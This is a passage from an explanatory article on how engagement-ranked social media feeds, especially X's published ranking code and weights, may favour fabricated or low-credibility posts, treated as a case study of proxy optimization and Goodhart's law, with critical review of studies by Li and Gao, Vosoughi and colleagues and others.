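# Engagement-ranked feeds as evidence on proxy optimization

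## How a feed turns predicted reactions into a ranking

A social media feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The large platforms now rank posts by engagement, which means users' recorded reactions, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. A model predicts how a given user would react to each available post, and the feed puts the posts with the strongest predicted reactions at the top. Researchers, journalists and former employees have argued for years over whether this kind of ranking helps false stories spread. The debate is also relevant to artificial intelligence more widely, because a feed is a machine-learning system that optimizes a stand-in for what people want.

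A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want, which is called the target. For a feed, the target might be posts that users value, or an accurately informed public. A platform can easily record likes, but it cannot record, for billions of views a day, whether each post left its reader better informed.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it hard. It takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Suppose that posts with many likes really are better than average. A system that searches thousands of posts for the highest predicted likes will find good posts, but it will also find posts that draw likes for some unrelated reason, such as flattering the reader's side in a quarrel. People who post for a living will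 notice, and will write more of them. (Researchers have since split the law into several variants, according to how the proxy and the target come apart.)

According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these are proxies for attention, which the companies sell to advertisers. Feeds are in that sense "good for advertisers first and users second". Engagement therefore tracks the company's target more closely than the user's, and it tracks the target of a public that needs accurate news less closely still. If a feed spreads fabrications while engagement rises, it has failed the public but may have served the company well.

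Feeds are still a useful test case. They are deployed products with billions of users, and they have run long enough for publishers and users to adapt to them. They are also partly documented, which is rare for commercial systems of this size. Most laboratory demonstrations of Goodhart's law use a small model and a target that the experimenter specified in advance. With feeds, the target is in dispute and outsiders have to infer how the feed is optimized, but any effect they find has occurred in a real system.

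### From a pool of candidates to a ranked list

Outsiders know X's ranking best because the company, then called Twitter, released much of its recommendation system's code on March 31, 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how it worked. When a user opened the For You feed, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts. Roughly half came from accounts the user followed, and the software found the rest through networks of related accounts and communities. The light ranker, a small logistic regression that needed little compute, then narrowed the pool. The heavy ranker, a neural network, evaluated the remaining posts using several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each post, it estimated separate probabilities that the user would reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video,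 or give negative feedback.

A list of probabilities does not put posts in order. For that the software needs one number per post, and X gets it from a weighted sum, the additive score:

S = Σ w_k p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this post, and w_k is the weight the company has given that action. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Facebook has used a similar points scheme. Li and Gao distinguish estimating p_k, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, from setting w_k, which is a judgment about what a reaction is worth and which the company can change quickly.

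X published a second version on January 20, 2026. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had promised the release and said he would repeat it every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, an openly released model from Musk's AI company xAI. In the code's description, as updated in May, X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (X, 2026). The 2023 network took in thousands of features that engineers had chosen, whereas the transformer uses the user's recent likes, replies and shares to learn what they are likely to react to.

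The stages around the ranker stayed broadly the same after the change of model. One component holds recent posts from followed accounts in memory. Another represents users and posts as vectors and retrieves posts from accounts the user doesn't follow if the posts' vectors are close to the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The transformer scores the remaining posts. It cannot compare them with one another, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. A weighted sum of predicted actions still determines the order of the feed.

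The code then adjusts the sum in several ways. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, gives the figures. The code multiplies the score of an author's second post in a batch by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and later ones by less, down to a floor of 0.25. (The sequence fits 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^n, where n is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher.) Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. If the negative predictions for a post outweigh the positive ones, the code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero. An exploration rule can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth place in the feed. This gives newcomers a chance to be seen, presumably including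 new accounts created to post hoaxes.

Scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, of which 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares in case the visibility checks that follow ranking drop some posts. Those checks can also let a post through or put it behind a warning. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 26 of the checks apply only when the reader doesn't follow the author, so a post can disappear from recommendations and still reach the author's followers.

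This chain has no separate term for accuracy. X's description lists fifteen predicted actions, from liking a post to reporting it, but no prediction of whether the post is true. Accuracy can still affect the ranking indirectly. Readers who spot a fabrication may report it or mark it "not interested", and the ranker can learn to predict those reactions. A classifier or a fact-checker may also flag the post, and the platform may then lower its score, which is called demotion. X's code includes classifiers for spam, for categories of post and for breaches of its rules. None of these mechanisms would lower the score of a well-made fabrication that breaks no rule and irritates nobody.

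### The weights now, and how they have moved

The January and May releases showed the formula but not the numbers. X added them on August 13, 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The fullest list is in Foreground Digital (2026), *X published the real rules of reach*. Foreground Digital is a marketing agency, so it is not a fully disinterested source, but its list agrees with Li and Gao on the reply weight and with *A Like Is Worth 0.5* on likes, copied links, reports and viewing time. The source for early December is Mick (2026), *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who uses an AI model to read each release.

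| Predicted action | August 2026, from Foreground Digital | Early December 2026, from Mick |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20.0 | 20 |
| Reply | 5.0 | base weight not listed |
| Quote | 5.0 | not listed |
| Share by direct message | 5.0 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4.0 | 4 |
| Repost | 1.0 | not listed |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 | not listed |
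| Block the author | -31.2 | -31.2 |
| "Not interested" | -43.2 | -55.72 |
| Mute the author | -58.8 | -58.8 |
| Report | -234 | -234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer at a time, not counts of what people have already done. Many people misread the weights when they came out, and within days a claim had spread on X that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Some of a weight's size also compensates for how rare an action is. Few people report a post or copy its link, so the predicted probabilities are tiny, and with a small weight they would have no influence on the ranking. A 0.1% chance that a viewer copies the link adds 0.02 to the August score, the same as a 4% chance of a like. Antipov's headline is right about the coefficients, but it does not follow that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like.

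The cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 was large, as a rough calculation from Li and Gao's data suggests. The 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election in their dataset drew an average of 3.81 replies, 8.31 reposts and 39.35 likes. With the 2023 weights, replies supply about 65% of the weighted total from these three actions. Lowering the reply weight to 5.0 reduces that share to about 41%, slightly less than the share from likes. These observed averages are a crude substitute for the reactions the ranker predicts for each viewer, and the current formula has many other terms.

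X restored some of the reply weight for original posts from mutuals (people who follow the user and whom the user follows back). These posts get a bonus of 15 on the reply term, which brings it to 20. This appears to be the change that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced in July 2026. Bier said that friends had been turning up too rarely and that the reply section had come to feel like a battleground with strangers, according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). Predicted replies were meant to be a proxy for conversation, but arguments with strangers also produce replies.

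X has kept changing the weights since August. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" has shrunk relative to likes, from the equivalent of 86 predicted likes in August to 79 now, because the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Mick records five successive values for the "not interested" weight, from -43.2 in August to -55.72 in December, and reads them as a growing penalty. Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says predicted replies to a post with the reply label "are not counted" in its ranking. X has also built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts that draw more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, a pattern it calls "negativity". The election posts in Li and Gao's data drew about 21 reposts per 100 likes.

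The 2026 formula also counts predicted viewing time. The formula Twitter published in 2023 apparently did not predict whether a user would linger on a post, which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* People linger on trashy posts that they would never choose to share, so a ranker that optimizes for lingering will serve more of them. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk described new models that better predict how long users view a post and whether they read it to the end. Finishing a long post is arguably better evidence of value than pausing over it. X had not explained when the models would take effect or how much weight their predictions would get relative to likes and replies.

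### What X has not published

In its 2023 release, Twitter withheld the trained models and the data used to train them, because releasing either would have exposed users' private behavior. It also withheld most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, fearing that people would use it to evade detection. Narayanan thought the missing data mattered more than any missing code. Training data usually affects a model's behavior more than the training method does, because the data contain the patterns of user behavior that a recommender exploits. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted" but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic.

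The 2026 releases go much further and include the weights, many of the filters and a small, two-layer pre-trained version of the ranker that anyone can run. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, stressed this last point in a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). But the small model doesn't show what the production model has learned, and the move to a transformer has made that gap matter more. In 2023, a reader of the code could at least see which features engineers had chosen to feed the ranker. Now most of what determines a prediction is in the trained parameters. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, raised a related doubt about whether publication would bring clarity, because the Grok model's role in setting priorities remained unclear.

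Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as several readers objected under the Slashdot report. For example, Mick found every part of the mechanism for reply-bait labels in the public code except the final switch inside the ranking, and could only guess that it was on.

Even with the complete code, outsiders could not tell how much a change in score affects a post's reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach only through a feedback loop in which a higher place brings more reactions, and those reactions change later predictions. The true boost could be smaller or larger, and only the company's own experiments would reveal it. The same caution applies to every weight in the table above. The weights determine the order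 of posts in one feed at one moment, and how far a fabricated story travels over a week has to be measured separately.

### A worked example

To illustrate how the sum behaves, suppose a ranker is scoring two posts for a certain user, one linking to a reported news story and the other to a fabricated one. For the reported story, it predicts a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 5% of a like. For the fabricated one, it predicts 1%, 8% and 20%.

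| | Reported story | Fabricated story |
|---|---|---|
| Reply, at 13.5 | 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.270 | 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.135 |
| Repost, at 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.010 | 1.0 × 0.08 = 0.080 |
| Like, at 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.100 |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.305 | 0.315 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.135 | 0.230 |

With the 2023 weights, the fabricated story scores slightly higher than the reported one. It has half as many predicted replies, but its predicted reposts and likes make up the difference. A reply weight above 14.5 would have put the reported story first. With a reply weight of 5.0, the fabricated story scores 70% more than the reported one. It would stay ahead even if it came from a stranger and lost a quarter of its score (0.173 against 0.135).

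This example illustrates the arithmetic with made-up probabilities. They favor the fabrication, which draws more than three times as many reactions in total, although Li and Gao note that posts linking to unreliable sites do not necessarily get more engagement overall. The probabilities are also high compared with the election data, where likes came to about 2% of impressions and replies to about 0.2%. Dividing all six by ten would not change the ranking.

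The example also leaves out most of the current formula, and the missing terms could easily reverse the result. Under the August weights, if the predicted chance that this user copies the link is 0.5% for the reported story and zero for the fabrication, the reported story gains 0.1 and moves ahead, 0.235 to 0.230. If instead the predicted chance that the user reports the fabrication is 1 in 2,000, that post loses 0.117 and drops behind. The formula cannot establish whether real fabrications attract enough reports, or accurate stories enough copied links, to change the order. The arithmetic shows only that a post can reach the top on quick reactions alone, and that lowering the reply weight makes this easier.

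### Fabricated posts, false claims and low-credibility sources

The second post was easy to call "fabricated" because it was invented for the example. Researchers have made different choices about what to label. Fabricated content is content whose central claim, image or source somebody made up. A false claim is any statement that turns out to be untrue, and people often make one in good faith, by misreading a study or passing on an early casualty figure. A low-credibility source is an account or web domain that raters have judged to publish false claims repeatedly. Raters apply this last label to the publisher without judging each post.

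The categories overlap but are not identical. A generated photograph of a real flood is fabricated, even though the claim it illustrates is true. A careful newspaper sometimes prints an error, and a site on every blacklist may carry accurate sports results.

Many studies label sources because doing so takes little effort and works on millions of posts. Li and Gao add another reason: when a new post comes up for ranking, nobody has yet checked its claim, but the domain it links to is already known. That is a good reason to use source labels in a scoring rule, but they miss most posts when the aim is to find out how fabrications fare. Only about 10% of the posts in Li and Gao's data contain a link, and only 2.2% link to a domain on either of their two lists (0.82% to low-credibility sites and 1.38% to mainstream ones). A made-up screenshot with no link gets no label. The low-credibility list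 also includes some sites whose factual reporting its raters call "mixed", and such sites presumably publish plenty that is true.

Studies that label different things can therefore disagree without either being wrong. For example, a ranking might double the exposure of false posts and leave true ones unchanged, while 30% of the posts from a group of blacklisted sites are false. A study of individual claims would find that exposure to false posts doubled. A study of sources would find that exposure to the blacklisted sites rose by only 30%, because the other 70% of their posts were unaffected. The average of these two results would measure neither effect. A study of sources can also overstate how much a ranking favors falsehood, since blacklisted sites may differ from mainstream ones in tone, topic or politics. If their posts are angrier, a ranking that favors anger would lift the accurate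 ones too. Studies that rely on fact-checkers' verdicts tend to miss false claims that never spread, because fact-checkers mostly look at claims that already have.

Several kinds of evidence bear on what feeds do with such content, and much of the dispute is over how much each kind can establish. In audits, researchers run sock puppets, usually automated accounts that imitate users, and record what the platform shows them. This captures the feed's output directly, but the accounts are not people. Platform data and outside counts of engagement cover huge numbers of real users, though they seldom reveal what those users would have seen under another ranking. Without that baseline, researchers cannot measure amplification, the extra exposure that a ranking gives. Leaked internal documents describe experiments that only the company could run, but outsiders see only what the leaker selected. Field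 experiments randomly assign real users to different feeds and so provide the strongest evidence about cause, usually over a few weeks or months and only for the outcomes researchers chose to measure. In surveys, researchers ask users what they wanted to see. Published code and simulations built on it, such as Li and Gao's, let a researcher change the scoring rule while holding everything else fixed, but they replace the users with a model of them.

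## Why the scoring rule can favour fabricated posts

The best-known evidence that falsehood does well on social media is older than any of the published code. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 rumor cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 in *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018). A cascade is an original post and the unbroken chain of reposts that follows from it. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, went back to the post that prompted each reply, and labeled that post's cascade true, false or mixed according to the fact-checkers' verdict.

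True stories were rarely reposted by more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones were routinely reposted by between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to be reposted by 1,500 people. The data do not show how many people saw a story without reposting it. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so larger followings do not explain the result. After controlling for the author's following, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be reposted. Removing suspected bots did not change the overall result. They favoured novelty as the explanation because false rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the replies expressed more surprise and disgust. They did not claim that novelty caused the reposts.

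The sample contains only claims that a fact-checker thought worth checking, as Poynter (2018) complained when news outlets reported the study as a comparison of truth and lies. Most accurate news is never in doubt and so never entered the data. Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by asking three students to rate 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumor-detection program had selected those cascades, so routine true news was presumably still missing.

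*Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) found the opposite in a sample chosen differently. It covered 15,256 posts that volunteers had checked during the pilot of Birdwatch, now called Community Notes. Posts the volunteers called misleading drew about 37% fewer reposts than posts they called not misleading, after controls for the author's following and other traits. Only 872 posts were in the not-misleading group, and people probably vouch for a post mainly when it is prominent and under attack. Neither this sample nor the earlier one represents everything on Twitter.

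### Reposts mix human choice with exposure

Larger cascades are usually deeper and broader too, so "farther, deeper and more broadly" might be one finding counted three times. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) by subsampling the Twitter data so that the true and false cascades had the same sizes. The differences in shape disappeared. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still had different shapes after matching, so the method does not erase every difference.

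In simple models of epidemics, infectiousness is the average number of people each infected person infects. Juul explains in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that higher infectiousness makes large outbreaks more likely, but among outbreaks of a given size, it doesn't change how likely each possible tree of infections is. The Twitter data fit this pattern, so false news seems to spread by much the same process as true news, only with a higher rate of transmission. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) concluded that flagging long chains or restraining accounts with many followers would slow true and false stories alike.

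This narrows the question but doesn't show how much a ranker contributes. A story's reposts equal the number of people who see it times the share of them who repost it, and infectiousness in the Twitter data combines the two. Suppose people are 30% more willing to repost a false story, and a ranker that has learned this shows it to 30% more people. The story then gets 69% more reposts, almost the 70% that Vosoughi and colleagues found. Without view counts, this case can't be distinguished from one in which people are 69% more willing to repost the story and the ranker has no effect.

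False stories probably had some advantage from human choice alone, because most of the years that Vosoughi and colleagues studied came before Twitter ranked its feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports that the feed ran in reverse chronological order until 2016, when the company introduced machine-learned ranking. That February, users could opt in to seeing selected posts at the top of the feed, and Fortune (2016) reported that Twitter would switch these on for everyone within weeks. But the number of false rumors also peaked at the end of 2016, and Vosoughi and colleagues do not model the change of feed in their study.

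Twitter had a way to separate the two causes, because in 2016 it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter staff, compared that group with users on the ranked feed, but they studied politicians and news outlets and left misinformation to future work. Even this comparison would miss some of the effect, because people with chronological feeds see what their friends with ranked feeds repost.

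### One like for 1/27 of a reply

Li and Gao study the scoring formula. They sort reactions by the effort required, separating likes and reposts, which take one click and are often made without reading, from replies and quotes, which the user has to write. The division comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking.

Under Twitter's 2023 weights, a predicted like counted for 1/27 as much as a predicted reply (0.5 against 13.5). This ratio was the same whether a post was expected to draw many replies or none. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility, and they argue that it lets a post rise in the ranking on quick reactions even when nobody is expected to engage with it at length. The weights did limit this effect, since a post that a user was certain to like and repost scored 1.5 from those two reactions,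 about as much as another post would score from an 11% chance of a reply.

The formal version starts from any scoring rule Φ that turns a list of predicted probabilities p into a score. For a quick reaction j and a slow reaction i, the exchange rate is

ρ_ij = (∂Φ/∂p_j) / (∂Φ/∂p_i)

This is the amount of predicted slow reaction that a little more predicted quick reaction can replace without changing the score. A rule is fungible if every ρ_ij is a positive constant, whatever the predictions. Li and Gao prove that Φ is fungible if and only if

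Φ(p) = g(Σ c_k p_k)

where g is an increasing function (g′ > 0) and the c_k are positive weights that sum to 1. Only one set of weights fits a given rule. In words, any rule that trades quick reactions for slow ones at fixed rates puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum. The proof is short. If the exchange rates never change, the direction in which the score rises fastest never changes either, so posts with equal scores lie on parallel flat surfaces, as they do under a weighted sum.

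The theorem is useful because it reduces the search for a better fungible ordering to a search over weights. A fungible rule can treat reactive and reflective engagement differently by giving them weights of 0.5 and 13.5, so Li and Gao go too far when they read the theorem as ruling this out. However, such a rule cannot discount a like because the post is expected to draw no replies.

The theorem doesn't concern truth or falsehood, so the connection has to come from data. In a comparison that involves no simulation, Li and Gao took 3,116 of their 2024 election posts that linked to low-credibility sites and 6,853 that linked to mainstream ones, matched on total engagement. The low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, the mainstream ones averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts, and both averaged about 8 likes. Excluding likes, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement of an average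 low-credibility post and 46.4% for an average mainstream one. This large gap in percentages comes from a difference of about half a reply and half a repost per post.

### Rules that require replies first

If the problem is that likes can make up for missing replies at a fixed rate, the remedy is a rule that gives likes less weight when few replies are predicted. Li and Gao call such rules reflective-gated and test three of them. S_slow is the weighted sum of predicted replies and quotes, S_fast is the weighted sum of predicted likes and reposts, and S_add is their sum.

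The multiplicative gate scores a post as S_slow × (1 + α S_fast), so quick reactions can raise the score of a post expected to draw replies but add nothing to a post expected to draw none. With α = 1, the gate reverses the order in the previous section's worked example. The reported story, with 0.270 from replies and 0.035 from quick reactions, scores 0.279, while the fabricated one, with 0.135 and 0.180, scores 0.159.

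The ratio gate divides S_add by 1 + α S_fast/(S_slow + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The threshold gate multiplies S_add by σ((S_slow − θ)/scale), where σ is the logistic function. This multiplier rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as S_slow increases, and is one half when S_slow equals the threshold θ.

Outsiders can't try these rules on X, so Li and Gao built a simulation from their dataset of election posts. They trained a small neural network to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes from 18 features of the author, the post and the time of day, none of which is the post's wording. The network makes one set of predictions per post, whereas X makes a separate set for each viewer, so the simulated feed is not personalized.

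A scoring rule then turns the predictions into a score, and the score sets the post's exposure:

E = β × S / median(S)

Li and Gao set β at 100.9, so a post with the median score gets about 101 exposures. Whether a post then gets any reaction is random, and about 22% do. For those posts, the simulation samples numbers of replies, reposts, likes and quotes that vary widely around E × p_k. Everything except the scoring rule stays fixed, so any change in the outcome comes from the rule.

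The simulation reproduced the average number of replies (8.9, against 8.2 in the data), total engagement, the share of replies and the time to peak activity, with no statistically significant differences. The match on replies is weak support because Li and Gao had tuned the simulation to reply counts. A better test used 18,884 labeled posts for which X had recorded impressions. Low-credibility posts received on average 0.334 times as many impressions as mainstream posts, compared with 0.372 times in the simulation. However, the simulation spread exposure too evenly. The top tenth of posts received 82.5% of simulated exposure, compared with 98.1% of real impressions.

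For the main test, Li and Gao drew 2,500 low-credibility posts and 2,500 mainstream posts and ran each rule 100 times. They measured the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of mainstream posts. A negative number in the table means that a rule gives low-credibility posts less exposure, relative to mainstream posts, than the additive score does.

| Scoring rule | Change in the difference, in exposures per post |
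|---|---|
| Multiplicative gate, α = 1 | -16.1 |
| Ratio gate, α = 1 | -2.6 |
| Threshold gate, θ = 1 | -37.8 |
| Additive score with the reply weight halved | +1.5 |

All four changes are statistically significant. Their directions also stayed the same when Li and Gao retrained the network, changed its design or used posts from another week.

### Changing the weights

The theorem implies that changing the weights covers every fungible ordering, so Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights. Of these, 74.3% favoured low-credibility posts more than the published weights did. Only 1.0% achieved at least half the effect of the threshold gate. The best set achieved 74.6% of the gate's effect by putting all the weight on quotes, which no platform would do. Among sets that ranked posts much as the published weights did (a rank correlation of at least 0.95), the best achieved 24.3%.

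Li and Gao also tested the weights that X published in August. The estimated effect was +0.8 exposures with a standard error of 0.71, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the order of posts barely changed (a correlation of 0.995). The test covers only the four reactions in the simulation and omits the rest of the August formula, including copied links and reports.

These results are good evidence that modest changes to the weights do little in this simulation. They are weaker evidence for Li and Gao's larger claim, that the form of the rule matters and the weights do not. One reason is a piece of algebra. When α = 1 and ε is negligible, the ratio gate simplifies:

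(S_slow + S_fast) / (1 + S_fast/S_slow) = S_slow

The ratio gate is equivalent to the additive score with the weights on likes and reposts set to zero. Yet Li and Gao count the ratio gate as a success for gating and the change of weights as a failure of re-weighting. The two results agree. The ratio gate's effect is about 7% of the threshold gate's, and Li and Gao report 6.9% for the change of weights.

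Another reason is that the theorem concerns the order of posts, while exposure in the simulation depends on the size of the score. Squaring every additive score would keep the same order and leave the rule fungible, but it would give high-scoring posts a much larger share of exposure. The 2,083 sets of weights therefore do not cover everything a fungible rule could do in this simulation. The way exposure is scaled also accounts for some of the threshold gate's apparent strength. The gate cuts the scores of many posts, which lowers the median, and dividing by a lower median raises the exposure of posts that pass. Li and Gao acknowledge this for the strictest settings, where the effect reaches an absurd -2,189 exposures per post.

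They therefore judge the gate's practical benefit by shares of a fixed total exposure. The share going to low-credibility posts falls by a relative 5.0% when θ = 1 and by about 8% at the strictest thresholds, 2.0 and 2.2. The matching gains for mainstream posts imply that low-credibility posts started with roughly 44% of the exposure and ended with about 41%.

Even this may overstate what users would notice. The top 10% of posts are the same with or without the gate, as are at least 98% of the top 20%. Li and Gao present this as good news for platforms, since the posts that get the most engagement keep their places. But a feed shows each user a few dozen posts out of thousands, and almost all real impressions go to a small minority of posts, so a rule that mostly reorders the middle of the ranking might change little of what users see.

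### Low-credibility posts were already behind

On X, low-credibility posts received about a third as many impressions as mainstream posts on average. Even among the posts matched on engagement, the additive rule gave them lower scores, 3.94 on average against 4.42. The gates push them further back, which widens the gap in the everyday sense. Li and Gao describe the gates as narrowing a gap, which wrongly suggests that low-credibility posts were ahead.

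The "advantage" in Li and Gao's argument is therefore that low-credibility posts get more exposure from the additive score than they would from a score that required replies. The simulation supports this claim. It does not establish that X's ranking gives such posts more exposure than a chronological feed would, because Li and Gao did not simulate one. Despite the paper's title, the simulation also cannot explain why false stories travel faster. Exposure fades over the same 24-hour schedule for every simulated post, and reposts bring no new viewers, so the simulation leaves out the person-to-person spread that Vosoughi and colleagues measured.

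The raw ratio of one third is not a fair measure of the ranking either, because mainstream outlets have larger followings. Corsi (2023) tried to allow for this in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* by comparing low-credibility and high-credibility posts that had similar engagement and came from accounts of similar size. In data from two weeks in January 2023, the low-credibility posts had 19.2% more impressions for COVID-19 and 95.8% more for climate change.

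The two results are compatible. A low-credibility post can have a small audience overall and still have a larger one than a mainstream post with the same engagement. But the extra audience is hard to attribute to the ranker. Engagement depends on impressions, so a post with more views for the same engagement drew reactions from a smaller share of its viewers. Corsi's groups were also broad, with four levels of engagement and four of followers. Most of the difference came from the top level of both, where engagement and follower counts can still vary enormously.

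### Sources, claims and the meaning of a reply

The main result applies only to the 2.2% of posts with a source label. Li and Gao checked the rest by mixing 5,000 unlabeled posts with 5,000 labeled ones. The unlabeled posts moved up slightly on average under the threshold gate. This suggests that the gate does little unintended harm, but unlabeled fabrications could be among the posts that moved up.

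The most important result for fabricated content comes from Li and Gao's test of the gate on individual claims. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 labeled posts without seeing which sites the posts linked to. The gate moved the posts rated misleading down slightly less than the others. They then matched their data with Community Notes and found 851 posts with a note, including 805 that were rated misleading in the notes. The posts with notes relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would again move them down slightly less. Li and Gao conclude that predicted engagement carries little information about whether a claim is true, and they do not offer the gate as a detector of misinformation.

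Adding a simple classifier that flags misleading posts from their text did help. When Li and Gao gave it a small weight, misleading posts moved down more than others, but posts that relied on quick reactions still lost nearly as much as before. They trained the classifier on the same 400 ratings, although they scored each post with a version that had not been trained on it, and they call the result a proof of concept.

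The signal the gate detects may have little to do with credibility itself. Replies make up a larger share of engagement on long posts and on posts from accounts with many followers. When Li and Gao limited the network's inputs to follower count, text length and the presence of a link, the multiplicative gate still lowered the scores of low-credibility posts relative to mainstream ones. They count this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that much of the effect could come from lowering the scores of short posts by small accounts, which would hurt many honest users.

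The whole argument also depends on treating a reply as a sign of thought. Writing a reply takes more effort than tapping a heart, but so does writing an insult, and replies are often hostile. The false rumors that Vosoughi and colleagues studied drew replies expressing surprise and disgust. A fabrication that outrages people might therefore pass a reply gate easily, which could be part of why the gate fails on individual claims. Li and Gao tried other ways of dividing the reactions into quick and slow, and low-credibility sources lost exposure under each of them. The result for sources therefore does not depend on one arbitrary division, but it does not show that people who reply have thought about what they read.

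Finally, the simulated users never change their behavior, and the network never retrains on what they do. Li and Gao expect a gate to be harder to manipulate than the additive score, because fake replies cost more to produce than fake likes. But publishers would not need fake replies if they could provoke real ones. X has already had to build labels for posts that fish for replies, and a rule that required replies for reach would give people more reason to write such posts.

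## How publishers adapt to what the ranking rewards

Li and Gao's simulation runs every scoring rule on the same set of posts. On a real platform, the posts change too. Over weeks or months, publishers make more of whatever spreads widely, competitors copy them, and publishers whose posts rank low may give up. This adds a second feedback loop, slower than the one between users and the ranker.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a selection environment, by analogy with natural selection. The ranking affects which kinds of posts publishers make again. Most experiments on feeds test whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs, with mixed results. Clementson argues that the supply of information can get worse even where those short-term effects are small.

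The usual experiment is poorly suited to detecting how publishers adapt to ranking. If researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, publishers still get nearly all their traffic from ranked feeds and have no reason to change what they post. Both groups of users then read posts that publishers wrote with the ranking in mind.

A small advantage in clicks can compound. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20% of the posts on a topic are sensational, and that each gets 10% more clicks than a sober one because people enjoy it. If publishers match each month's output to the previous month's clicks, sensational posts make up 44% of the supply after a year. If the ranking raises the advantage to 20%, the share after a year is 69%, although a one-month experiment would have found only a modest difference in clicks. Real publishers have reputations to protect and readers get bored,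 so actual growth would probably be slower.

Even in this example, readers' tastes alone more than double the sensational share. Publishers catered to those tastes long before feeds existed, and would do so under a chronological feed. To show adaptation to the ranking, a researcher needs a case where publishers changed their output after the ranking changed, while readers' tastes stayed the same.

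A proper test would change the ranking for most of a publisher's audience. A platform could do this by changing the ranking in some countries but not in others with different languages, since few publishers serve both. Researchers outside the platform could wait for a sudden change in the ranking and compare publishers who depend on the platform with similar ones who don't. In both designs, researchers would have to count what publishers post, because a new ranking changes what users see even if publishers keep posting the same things. They would also need to check claims for accuracy, since a publisher might become angrier without becoming less truthful.

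### A model of popularity feedback

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, February 2026), an economics paper, contains the most developed theory in this area. In its model, people want to learn an unknown quantity θ, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private estimate x, and each news item contains an estimate y. Both are normally distributed around θ, so the news is right on average and nobody sets out to deceive.

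People can see which side an item takes before they click, and more than half of them prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, a person may "highlight" the item, which stands for liking or sharing it. Only active users do this, and only when the item's estimate is within half a standard deviation of their own. The probability that a person is active depends on how extreme that person's estimate is. In the simplest version it is

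p_A(x) = 1 − exp(−½((x − θ̂)/σ_x)²)

where θ̂ is the dividing line between the two sides and σ_x is the standard deviation of people's estimates. Somebody exactly at the center never highlights anything. One standard deviation out, 39% of people are active, and two standard deviations out, 86% are.

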